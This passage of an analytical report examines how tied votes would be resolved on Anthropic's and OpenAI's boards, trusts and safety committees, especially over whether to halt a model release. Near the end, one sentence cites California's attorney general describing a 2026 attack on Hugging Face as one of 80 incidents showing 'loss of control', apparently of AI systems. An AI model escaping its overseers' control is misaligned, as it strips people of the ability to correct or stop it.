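|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 50% | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 57% | 5 |

The threshold is just above three-fifths, which suggests the drafters chose it so that three of five directors would not be enough. The trust could choose most of the board, but on the listed matters its directors also needed a vote from the investors' director or one of the Amodeis.

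The casting vote alone could not overcome this rule. After a tie on a board of six, the chief executive's side would have four of the seven votes, or 57 percent, so a motion on a listed matter would pass only if the investors' director supported it. Other supermajority rules limit the casting vote in the same way. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which covers the charter as of June 2024, reports that changing the trust's provisions required, among other things, the approval of 75 percent of the board.

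The investors' rights agreement is unpublished, so it is hard to judge how much the 61 percent rule mattered for safety. If the rule covered dismissing the chief executive, the trust's directors could not have done that alone, even on a full board. If it covered only matters such as new shares and mergers, it would rarely have affected a decision about a model.

Anthropic removed the rule from its charter in September 2026. According to loops, a narrower rule remained. If the investors' director did not approve certain new share issues, such as those for an employee option plan, terms protecting existing investors from dilution would apply. loops thinks the investors' agreement probably still gave that director some other powers. Such agreements often lapse at least partly when a company lists its shares, but Anthropic may have kept some of the terms.

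### Whether the casting vote survived the listing

The casting vote was still in the charter on 7 October 2026, about six weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. At the time, loops expected the company to amend the charter again immediately before the listing. Financial Express's and KSL's reports on the prospectus describe the trust's and co-founders' special shares but do not mention a casting vote. This omission is weak evidence that Anthropic dropped it, because both reports are mainly about shareholders' rights. It is therefore uncertain whether the chief executive still has the extra vote.

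If Anthropic did drop it, the main difference would be in the exceptional case where the board must approve a Risk Report. A tie would then block approval, so three cautious directors out of six could stop the company from going ahead.

### A safety committee of two

The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL reports that its members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell. A committee of two can tie if its members disagree.

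By default, a committee, like the board, needs a majority to make a quorum and a majority to pass a motion. In a committee of two, both majorities are two, so either member can block a motion by voting against it or staying away. The bylaws may let the remaining member appoint another director to replace a colleague who is absent or disqualified, but that does not help when both members are present and disagree.

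Anthropic may have given the committee a different rule, though the published accounts do not describe one. The chief executive's extra vote probably would not apply, because the charter grants it for board votes and he is not on the committee. If Narasimhan wanted to recommend a pause and Liddell did not, the natural next step would be to take the question to the full board. Amodei would have an ordinary vote there, and possibly the casting vote.

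It is also unclear how much a committee vote would settle, because the company's safety policy gives this committee no separate power to stop a release. The only effect of a tie might be that the board receives no recommendation. If the trust filled its vacant seat and the new director joined the committee, both the committee and the full board would have an odd number of members.

### Speed, accountability and a chief executive who reviews himself

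The best argument for the casting vote is that it breaks a tie quickly, while a court may take months to appoint a custodian. The casting vote also makes an application for a custodian less likely to succeed, because directors who can reach a majority with it are not deadlocked in the sense Delaware law requires.

The people who designed Anthropic's governance seem to have wanted stability. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with the company while it was planning the trust, told TheWrap that "they don't want their company to fall apart". She was discussing the trust, but a casting vote serves the same aim by keeping an evenly split board from paralysing the company.

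Speed is less valuable in decisions about releasing a model. Amodei can already halt a release without the board, so the extra vote does little to speed up an emergency pause. It can speed up an approval that half the directors have refused to give, but in that case a few more weeks of testing might be worth the delay.

The clause also makes one person responsible for the result. If a release caused severe harm after a tied vote, Amodei could not blame an indecisive board. But he would answer first to the directors who had just split evenly, and they would need a majority to dismiss him. The trust could create that majority by filling its vacant seat or replacing a director who had sided with him, so his accountability depends on how closely the trustees follow the board's work and how soon they act.

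The most serious objection is that the chief executive can judge his own decisions. If the board splits over a Risk Report, he can use his extra vote to uphold a report he has already approved as an executive. The conflict exception probably does not prevent this, because defending an earlier decision is not usually the kind of personal interest that disqualifies a director.

Anthropic has a different rule for disagreements among its co-founders. If they cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes are divided in proportion to the other shareholders' votes, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026).

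The company could also disallow the casting vote on motions that review the chief executive's own executive decisions, or give the casting vote on those motions to the lead independent director. Hastings could break a tie as quickly as Amodei, and the trust could remove him if it disliked the result. But he would know less about the model and, like Amodei, would already have taken a side.

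## Anthropic's trust and founders' share: who can overrule whom

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's directors, and Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders, normally chooses the rest. Neither can order Anthropic to release or withdraw a model. If the trustees or the co-founders dislike what the board or the chief executive has done, their main recourse is to change the directors.

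### What the trust can do

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which serves an aim rather than particular people. In an ordinary trust, the people for whom the property is held can sue the trustees for mismanaging it. Anthropic announced its trust in 2023 and gave it the company's own purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic balance shareholders' returns with that purpose and with the interests of the people its conduct affects.

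The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees now elect their own successors. Trustees serve one-year terms and have no financial interest in the company.

The trust's power over the board comes from a single Class T share. In late 2023 the trust could elect only one of the five directors, but its power grew with time and with the money Anthropic raised. The charter also entitles the trust to advance notice of some major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. loops presumes that this notice gives the trust a chance to stop those actions through its directors.

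Anthropic's prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They can advise the board but cannot dismiss the chief executive. They also cannot block a release, except perhaps in the rare cases where the company's safety policy requires them to approve a Risk Report.

### How the trust could break a tie on the board

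If six directors split evenly on a motion to delay a release, the trustees can break the tie by filling the trust's empty board seat with someone who favours the delay.

Legally, this could take as little as a day, because the trustees can normally act by written consent. By default, the trust's three remaining directors could also fill the seat.

Finding a suitable person takes longer. While the board seat was empty in 2026, the trustees were also recruiting new trustees. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined them in June, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

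Removing a director can be faster. Suppose two of the trust's three directors and one other director want the delay, while the trust's third director, the chief executive and one more director oppose it. The trustees could remove the trust's director who opposes the delay. That would leave five directors, one more than the quorum, and the motion would pass by three votes to two without a new appointment. The trustees could also push a release through by removing a cautious director.

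Removing a director over a single vote would be drastic, and people who value their independence might then refuse to serve. A new director might also disappoint the trustees, because directors must use their own judgment and also owe duties to shareholders. TheWrap predicts that directors "won't easily forget those who nominated them", but such loyalty would bind them less than an instruction.

The trustees might have little time to act. The June 2024 version of the charter gave the trust five calendar days' notice before a transfer of shares carrying at least half the votes. If a dispute over a model moved as quickly, the trustees could remove a director in time, but they probably could not recruit a new one unless they had already vetted candidates.

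### Five classes of share

In September 2026, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special class of shares for its co-founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Its prospectus, filed on Form S-1 on 26 October, describes five classes of shares. The table draws on accounts by Lichtenberg and NDTV Profit.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Economic rights |
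|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One vote per share, but only 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

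General votes cover most shareholder decisions, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the company recalculates the weight of the Class F share for each vote, so issuing more Class A shares does not dilute it.

Many companies now give founders extra votes. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41 percent of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, up from about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. Anthropic's arrangement is less common because the controlling share has no economic value and belongs to a group whose members must agree on how to vote it.

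Some of the largest shareholders cannot take part in these votes because they hold Class N shares. If a partner sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares become Class A and gain votes. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund, so the fund has no general vote either.

### How the co-founders use their share

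The members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority normally decides. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore control the share.

Each co-founder also has about 1.6 percent of the total vote through Class A shares, according to Financial Express. If four co-founders opposed the other three and every outside investor, the four would win by about 56.5 percent to 43.5 percent.

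With seven members, a yes-or-no question cannot tie unless someone abstains. But the co-founders could split three ways over candidates for the board, and Libnanews reports that some decisions need more than a simple majority. If one co-founder left, the remaining six could tie. (Benjamin Mann, whom people often call a co-founder, is not a member. Including him would have made the number even from the start.)

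If the co-founders cannot reach a majority, their share generally follows the Class A vote, according to Lichtenberg, Popular AI and Libnanews.

| Votes | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | 29.94% | 19.96% |
| Class F, following Class A | 30.06% | 20.04% |
| Total | 60% | 40% |

The Class F share does not change the proportions. If a majority of the co-founders had opposed the motion, it would have lost by about 70 to 30 percent.

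A tie among the co-founders therefore gives the decision to the Class A holders. The co-founders own about 22 percent of that class, but if they are evenly divided, their personal votes roughly cancel out. The outcome then depends on outside investors, even though, according to The Straits Times, Founder LLC is meant to insulate Anthropic's leaders from market forces.

Investors' influence in such a tie will probably grow. The co-founders have pledged to give away most of their equity, which would reduce their personal votes unless they kept voting rights over the donated shares. Dario Amodei has done this on a small scale and can vote about 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are accounts for charitable giving. The rule also counts only votes cast, subject to a quorum, so large funds that vote regularly may have more influence than their holdings alone would give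 them.

Anthropic could instead have treated a founders' tie as a vote against change. A merger normally needs a majority of all votes, including those not cast. If the Class F votes were not cast, the Class A holders could not approve a merger even unanimously, because they have only 49.9 percent of the votes. Under the actual rule, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes cast. If four-fifths of Class A shares voted and 60 percent of those votes favoured a merger, about 54 percent of all votes would support it, which is enough.

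A vote against change would be the more cautious default for a merger that might give a less careful owner control of a dangerous model. It would work less well for board elections, where the existing directors might stay in office and the shareholders could reach the kind of deadlock that allows a Delaware court to appoint a custodian.

Since shareholders do not vote on releasing models, a founders' tie would affect a release only indirectly, through the choice of directors. On a board of seven, investors could choose at most the three directors not chosen by the trust. The trust's four directors could still outvote those three if they agreed, but if one of the four sided with the investors' choices, they would form a majority. The tie-breaking rule is therefore most dangerous when the co-founders and the trust's directors are divided at the same time.

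### One founder or seven

Mark Zuckerberg controls the shareholder vote at Meta and Elon Musk controls it at SpaceX, so a shareholder deadlock cannot normally arise at either company. The Straits Times notes that SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Musk. But other shareholders cannot force a change when they notice a problem. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had tried to raise the subject at annual meetings.

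Anthropic's structure at least requires Amodei to persuade three other co-founders. How much this limits him depends on how willing they are to oppose him. The seven co-founders left OpenAI together, and The Straits Times describes them as still united five years after founding the company. The others also hold senior jobs under Amodei, though their large shareholdings make them less dependent on those jobs than most executives are.

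The outcome of a dispute might also depend on who counts as a continuing founder. If founders must work at Anthropic to keep that status, a chief executive could change the majority in Founder LLC by dismissing two founders who opposed him.

### When the founders' share ends

The Class F share begins to lapse if the number of eligible co-founders, out of seven, stays below three for 90 consecutive days. Libnanews reports that Anthropic then takes the share back without payment after a further 450 days. The whole process would take about 18 months. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

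Until then, if only three co-founders remained, any two of them could normally direct 50.1 percent of the vote. If only two remained and the share kept its votes during the 450 days, the Class A holders would decide every disagreement between them.

Once the Class F stock is gone, Class A investors will elect the directors whom the trust does not choose, but they will not be able to replace them all at once. The Standard reports that the board will be divided into three groups of similar size, serving staggered three-year terms. If one of the investors' three seats came up for election each year, filling all three would take three annual meetings. Companies have long used staggered boards to discourage hostile takeovers.

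Staggered terms could also slow down the trust. By default, Delaware law lets shareholders remove members of a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct. A charter can make an exception, and Anthropic's would need one for the trust's directors. Without it, the trustees could no longer remove those directors without cause, which is the quickest way to end a tie, just as they became the most powerful group in the company.

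### When the trustees and the co-founders disagree

When the board is full, the trust has the stronger position, because its four directors could probably dismiss Amodei. The co-founders could not use their Class F share to remove those directors. They could still threaten to leave, which would be a serious threat because they include the heads of Anthropic's computing and science.

The trust's directors and the co-founders can each block a merger or an ordinary charter amendment, so the company stays as it is unless both agree. Delaware law normally requires the board to approve such a proposal before shareholders vote on it. The trust's directors can therefore refuse to put it forward, and the co-founders can defeat it if it reaches the shareholders.

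It therefore matters whether anyone can take away the trust's powers. In 2023 Anthropic said it expected most changes to the trust to have the trustees' agreement. But it also included a supermajority override, which lets a very large share of shareholders change or remove the trust's powers without that agreement. The required majorities would rise as the trust gained power, because the company would have had more time to correct mistakes and the stakes would be higher.

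The March 2025 charter gave shareholders two ways to override the trust. One required approval from holders of 85 percent of the voting stock. The other required approval from holders of 75 percent of the founders' shares, 50 percent of the preferred shares from the company's first major funding round (Series A), and 75 percent of the other voting preferred shares.

Anyone with just over 15 percent of the voting stock could block an override by the single 85 percent vote. If the seven co-founders held equal numbers of founders' shares, any two of them could block an override in the vote by separate groups, because the other five would have only about 71 percent of those shares. Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so they could not help reach either threshold.

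The June 2024 charter required a 75 percent board vote to change the trust's provisions, which meant four directors on a board of five. Once the trust had elected three of the five, any two of those three could have blocked a change. Where the requirement applied, shareholders could therefore override the trustees only if at least two trust-elected directors voted for the change.

The charter changed again in September 2026, and loops found no way for shareholders to override the trust in the new version. The Class T share could become an ordinary share only if the trust and large majorities of several other classes agreed. So loops concluded that any override must be in the unpublished trust agreement, which presumably lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

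Delaware's rule on class votes also makes it difficult to add an override later, because the trust, as the only holder of Class T, could veto a charter amendment that weakened its powers. An override therefore has to be part of the original arrangement. For example, the charter could cancel the Class T share automatically if enough other shareholders voted for this, or the trust agreement could let those shareholders dismiss the trustees.

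The listing may have introduced another way to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the October prospectus that the co-founders can do so if the employees join them. This does not necessarily contradict loops, who was describing the charter before the listing. Popular AI reports that the employees' Class E shares vote on specified protections, so a change to the trust's powers may need approval from both Class E and Class F. The published accounts do not give a threshold for such a vote.

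If Mowshowitz is right, the power to override the trust has moved from a broad group of shareholders to people inside the company. Investors want some protection against trustees who act unreasonably, but employees and co-founders have interests of their own. If the trust's directors held back a profitable model, the people who built it, and whose shares would fall in value, could help decide whether the trust kept its power. Employees might also worry about safety and side with the trustees, which they could do more effectively by voting than by resigning.

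Anthropic has planned for the loss of the Class T share. According to The Standard, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions even if the share's holder were not bound by the mission. Those provisions are hard to enforce, so they would be a much weaker safeguard than the trust.

### Who holds the trustees to account

The trust agreement lets Anthropic sue to enforce the trust's terms. Groups of shareholders can also sue if they have held a large enough stake for long enough, though the required size and period were undisclosed when the charter became public in 2024.

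Anthropic's board would ordinarily decide whether the company sued the trustees, who elect most of the board. Shareholders have more reason to sue trustees who cost them money than trustees who fail to stop a dangerous release. In either case they would probably have to show that the trustees had broken the trust's terms, and leaving a board seat empty for months may not break them. People outside the company, whom the trust exists partly to protect, apparently have no right to enforce it.

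Trustees who choose their own successors do not need to please the co-founders or investors to keep their seats, which is useful if they have to oppose a popular release. But outsiders cannot easily replace them if they become inattentive or too close to management. The one-year terms do not solve this, because the trustees vote on who serves next. A majority could use those terms to drop a colleague who kept objecting.

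Vacancies have been a recurring problem. Jason Matheny, the chief executive of the research organisation RAND, left the trust in December 2023, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano left in April 2024. The trust went some time without replacing either of them. On 26 October 2026 it had four trustees and one empty seat. Besides Bernanke and Stubbs, the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

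Shah is the only one of the five original trustees still serving. The four current trustees have experience in global health, security, economics and physics, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. They may be good at choosing capable directors, but without expert advice they would find it harder to tell whether those directors had misunderstood a test of a dangerous model.

Four trustees can also split two to two. Anthropic's 2023 announcement gives no rule for a tie, though the trust agreement may contain one. If it does not, Delaware law's default is to divide the vote equally, which would not break the tie because there is only one Class T share. The same law lets someone voting jointly held shares ask the Court of Chancery to appoint an additional person to make a majority. However, the law may not apply if the share is registered in the trust's name.

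Until someone broke the tie, sitting directors would stay in office and vacant seats would go unfilled, so a board deadlock over a release could continue.

A fifth trustee would prevent most ties, but the other four have to elect that person. If they are already divided over how cautious Anthropic should be, they may well divide over the candidates too.

### The designers' case and the critics' reply

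Anthropic justifies the trust by pointing to the harm AI might do to outsiders. Customers and workers can negotiate with a company, but the people its AI might endanger usually have no contract with it. Only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so directors have strong reasons to put shareholders first. Anthropic therefore created the trust as what it called "a different kind of stockholder", which can choose directors but has no financial stake.

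On this view, the trust can be useful even if it never removes a director. A director who knows the trustees will decide on reappointment has a reason to take public safety seriously from the start. Anthropic meant the trust to act in rare and extreme situations and to give the company's leaders a reason to test models carefully. It did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions.

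The company also admitted that it might have got the design wrong. It called the trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others. Law professors from Yale and Harvard and lawyers from the firm Wilson Sonsini helped design the trust and look for weaknesses. The hard part was making it difficult to remove in a crisis but possible to repair if it worked badly.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic whether the same could happen there. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told them it could not. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken to Anthropic about the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a similar dismissal at Anthropic.

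Israel's answer was easier to defend in 2023, before the trust could choose enough directors to dismiss a chief executive against the co-founders' wishes. That ability may alarm investors, but without it the trust would have little power over the person with the most influence on releases.

Some critics object to the concentration of power. Popular AI accepts that the structure could protect long-term research from investors' demands for faster returns, but warns that a small group's judgments about safety and access may shape the Claude models for years. Protos complains that public shareholders must trust that the co-founders are suitable, because they cannot vote them out. Mowshowitz expects the co-founders to run Anthropic indefinitely through Class F, with the trust taking over only after enough of them have left.

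Others worry that outsiders cannot check how strong the trust is. In 2024 AI Lab Watch found that Anthropic had described shareholders' power over the trust only vaguely, and that the charter left most of AI Lab Watch's questions unanswered. loops argued in October 2026 that a company with a public mission should publish the trust agreement and the voting agreement without waiting for its listing. It is uncertain whether Anthropic has since filed the trust agreement.

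Publishing the agreement would show whether the trustees have a rule for ties, who can dismiss them, and whether they can choose any director they like. It would not make them act faster, but the agreement could also set a deadline for filling empty seats, perhaps 30 days. If the trustees missed it, the lead independent director or a court would choose from candidates the trustees had already approved.

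## OpenAI's documents: foundation control and the power to halt a release

Most of the people who appoint OpenAI's directors also sit on the company's board themselves, so a single disagreement can deadlock both the foundation's board and the company's. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, do not sit on the board they help to elect.

Since OpenAI reorganised on 28 October 2025, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that develops and sells the models. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, both have the same mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) benefits all of humanity. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object to the reorganisation after OpenAI accepted their conditions. Those conditions are the best public evidence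 of how the structure works, because some of the contracts and resolutions behind it are unpublished.

### How the foundation controls the company

Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the foundation holds a special class of the company's shares, Class N. As long as it keeps them, only the foundation's board can appoint the company's directors. The board can also remove directors, and OpenAI says it can do so at any time.

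The company's charter also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by campaigners who had opposed OpenAI's original plan. Shareholders other than the foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

That vote would be hard to win. At the restructuring, the foundation held 26 percent of the company, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. If all shareholders voted and the foundation opposed a removal, holders of about 90 percent of the other shares would have to support it. Microsoft could block the removal by siding with the foundation. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates that fundraising in March 2026 may have reduced the foundation's stake to 22.3 percent, which would lower the required share of the other votes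 to about 86 percent.

Shareholders who succeeded in removing directors still could not choose the replacements. The company had nine directors in early September 2026, so shareholders could remove three in a year and leave six. A board of six can tie, and it would stay at six until the foundation's directors agreed on whom to appoint.

The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its governance guidelines, change its mission, sell the company or its material assets, issue more Class N shares, create certain shares that carry a vote in electing directors, or change the charter or bylaws in ways that particularly harm the Class N holder. This requirement does not cover model releases.

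| Decision | Who votes | Votes needed | If the vote falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint a company director | Foundation's board | No published rule; a majority by default | The seat stays empty |
| Remove a company director | Foundation's board | No published rule; a majority by default | The director stays |
| Remove a company director | Company's shareholders | Two-thirds | The director stays |
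| Approve one of the six acts | Foundation's board | No published rule; a majority by default | The company may not go ahead |
| Halt a release | Safety and Security Committee | No published rule; a majority by default | Unclear |

The foundation's board can also give up the Class N shares, which would end the foundation's vetoes and its sole right to appoint directors.

### The Safety and Security Committee

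The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the foundation's board, has the power to halt a release. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter, is a director of the foundation but not of the company. He can attend the company's board meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors.

Public accounts name four other members. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman would serve alongside Kolter. Longterm Wiki, a weak source, still listed D'Angelo and Nakasone as members in October 2025. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who left Anthropic's trust in 2024, announced in September 2026 that he was joining the foundation's board and the committee. If all of them still serve, the committee has five members and can tie only when one is absent or abstains. If one has left, it has four and can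 tie even with everyone present.

The California memorandum describes the committee's power in two ways, which lead to different outcomes when the committee's vote is tied. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The foundation and the company must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. A tie blocks the release if the committee must approve it, but allows the release to go ahead if the committee can only order a halt.

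OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves the decision to the chief executive or his delegate, which suggests that the model would ship. But the framework predates the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain notes that the framework does not reflect the committee's power to stop a deployment.

In May 2026, Kolter gave some evidence that releases need the committee's approval when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had caused several delays by asking for more data "prior to final review", which suggests that it reviews models before release. He also said it had twice "sort of formally requested" a delay. A request sounds weaker than a veto, although Kolter added that nobody had resisted. The contract would probably show whether approval is required, but OpenAI has not published it or the foundation's resolution of 15 September 2024, which sets out the committee's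 authority.

It is also unclear whether the foundation's full board can reverse the committee's decisions. A board can ordinarily change the powers of a committee it created. The memorandum allows for this by requiring the foundation to notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority. Reversing a single decision might not count as such a change.

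The foundation's directors granted the committee its powers by unanimous written consent, which Delaware law requires when a board acts without a meeting. At a meeting, a majority of the directors could normally change those powers. If the committee ordered a halt and the full board tied on whether to reverse it, the halt would stand.

### What directors may consider on safety

For safety decisions, OpenAI Group's charter replaces the balancing duty that directors of a public benefit corporation normally have. According to the California Attorney General, directors deciding "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise" may consider only the mission and must disregard "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This includes every decision that members of the committee make in that role.

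A director who voted to release a model because a delay would cost shareholders money would break this rule. But directors who consider only the mission can still disagree. One might support a release because the model could speed up medical research, or because a less careful competitor might otherwise take the lead. Another might oppose it because the model could help someone attack a power grid. A director could also still make a financial argument by claiming that OpenAI needed the revenue to pursue its mission.

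The rule also depends on what counts as a safety or security issue, and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published its interpretation. If half the board thought a decision was about safety and the other half thought it was about product quality, they could disagree over which duty applied before they discussed the model.

### Tracing one split through three bodies

The foundation had ten directors in early September 2026, and Christiano's arrival made eleven if nobody left. All of the original ten except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Christiano's announcement mentions only the foundation's board.

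Suppose one member of the committee is absent, the other four, including Kolter and Christiano, split two to two on halting a model, and the question goes to the foundation's full board. If all eleven directors vote, they cannot tie. But if Sam Altman, the chief executive and a director on both boards, withdraws because the boards are reviewing his decision, the other ten could split five to five, and the motion to halt the release would fail.

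The directors could then take the question to the company's board, where eight of them would vote. Kolter and Christiano have no vote at the company, so the result would depend on how they had voted at the foundation.

| Body | Votes for and against a halt if Kolter and Christiano both want one | Votes if Kolter and Christiano disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Committee, with one member absent | 2–2 | 2–2 |
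| Foundation's board, without Altman | 5–5 | 5–5 |
| Company's board, without Altman | 3–5 | 4–4 |

If Kolter and Christiano disagree, the company's board ties because it consists of the same people minus one from each side. Another meeting won't break the tie unless someone changes their mind. If both want a halt, the company's board rejects it by five votes to three, even though no director has changed their mind. Keeping the committee's chair off the company's board makes him more independent of the company, but if he favours a halt, it also removes a vote for one from that board.

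The foundation would normally overcome resistance from the company's board by replacing that board's directors, but it cannot do so while its own board is tied. If none of the three bodies acts, Altman or his delegate can release the model unless the release needs the committee's approval.

Altman could also end the split by returning to the meeting. His vote would break the foundation board's tie, and the company board's too if it had split four to four. He would have the same influence as a chief executive with a casting vote, even though no clause grants him one.

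OpenAI's membership rules could make tied votes on the company's board more likely. OpenAI had until 28 October 2026 to ensure that a second director served only on the foundation's board. Christiano would satisfy Delaware's version of this condition if he stayed off the company's board. California's version refers to a "current" foundation director, so an existing director might have to leave the company's board. That would leave eight directors, who could split 4–4 with everyone present.

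The memorandum, Delaware's summary of its conditions and OpenAI's account of its structure contain no tie-breaking clause for these bodies. One might exist in the foundation's bylaws or the committee's unpublished resolution. Under the memorandum, if the company and the foundation cannot agree on what staff, technology and other support the company must provide to the foundation, the foundation's board decides. This rule would help a committee that wanted more researchers to examine a model, but only if the foundation's directors could agree to ask for them.

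A Delaware court could appoint a custodian for the company if a shareholder such as Microsoft applied. The judge would have to consider whether the foundation, which holds the Class N shares, could end the split by changing the company's board. The case for a custodian would be stronger if the foundation's own directors were tied. It is less clear who could apply for a custodian for the foundation itself, because it was formed in 2015 as a non-stock corporation. Members can take the place of shareholders in such a corporation, but it is unclear whether the foundation has any.

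### What the attorneys general can do

State officials have more authority over the foundation than over an ordinary company. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of non-profits, and the foundation's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state.

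The California memorandum requires the foundation to give the state's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review these transactions. Members of one of the foundation's committees must be available to meet with his office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter. Delaware's attorney general also receives advance notice of significant governance changes.

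None of this gives either attorney general a vote. OpenAI does not have to notify them before it releases a model, and the next quarterly meeting could easily come after the release. A tied board has not necessarily breached any condition, so an attorney general may have nothing to enforce until the deadlock leads to a breach.

Both officials can go to court. Disputes under the California memorandum belong in San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's written consent. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* adds that the two offices' decisions not to object depend on OpenAI meeting the conditions.

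Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the committee, for commercial reasons, failed to halt a dangerous release. The attorneys general would presumably have to show why the members voted as they did. The campaigners therefore want the committee to record its reasons when it makes each important decision. Without such records, a member who was worried about revenue could later describe the vote as a judgment about the mission.

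California sued OpenAI after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". It is uncertain whether the suit relies on the memorandum. The suit may lead to stronger safeguards, but it came too late to influence the decisions that preceded the attack. To get even a temporary order, a state would first have to learn about the danger and gather evidence.

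### Musk's lawsuit and the planned listing

Musk's lawsuit could have changed who votes on both boards. In April 2026 he asked the court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms* (2026). Not For Private Gain reports that in September the foundation still held its Class N shares, Altman was still a director, and the company had not amended its charter since the restructuring. So the suit had left formal control unchanged by then, though it produced the testimony about the committee's delays.

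OpenAI is also planning to list its shares, and in August 2026 its finance chief told employees it would be public in 2027 or sooner. If the listing involves any of the six acts that need the foundation's approval, a tie on the foundation's board would block that part of the plan. Directors who wanted the listing would then have a reason to compromise with colleagues who refused to agree on another decision, such as whether to release a model.

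Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive the listing. The contractual rights may be easier to weaken. The Class N rights are in the charter, and the foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to reduce them materially. The contract is between two bodies with mostly the same directors. Material amendments to the contract must go to the attorney general "promptly", although any material change to the committee's authority needs advance notice.

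### The argument over overlapping boards

OpenAI says it put almost all the foundation's directors on the company's board so that the mission and commercial success would advance together, and "to avoid fragmented governance". This overlap has advantages in a dispute over safety. The directors who oversee the mission hear about problems at the company first-hand, and both boards can meet on the same day. Two boards with different members might spend weeks arguing about which should decide. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), also stresses that the foundation, whose shares were then worth about $130 billion, has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

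OpenAI originally proposed a separate charity with no explicit role in AI safety. Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, called the final terms a substantial improvement on that plan, mainly because of the directors' duty on safety and the committee's power to halt a release.

Critics doubt that the foundation will use its powers against the company. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory" because no evidence showed it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony that the committee had formally requested a delay twice partly answers this criticism, even leaving aside the board's brief dismissal of Altman in 2023. But OpenAI has not explained when the committee made these requests or how serious the risks were. A company would accept a delay of a few days to finish its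 tests much more easily than the withdrawal of a successful product.

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. Six of the ten directors in early September also had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, according to Not For Private Gain. Taylor, for example, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are OpenAI customers. These ties make it harder for outsiders to believe that the directors can put commercial concerns aside when they consider safety, though they do not prove that a director would vote for a dangerous release.

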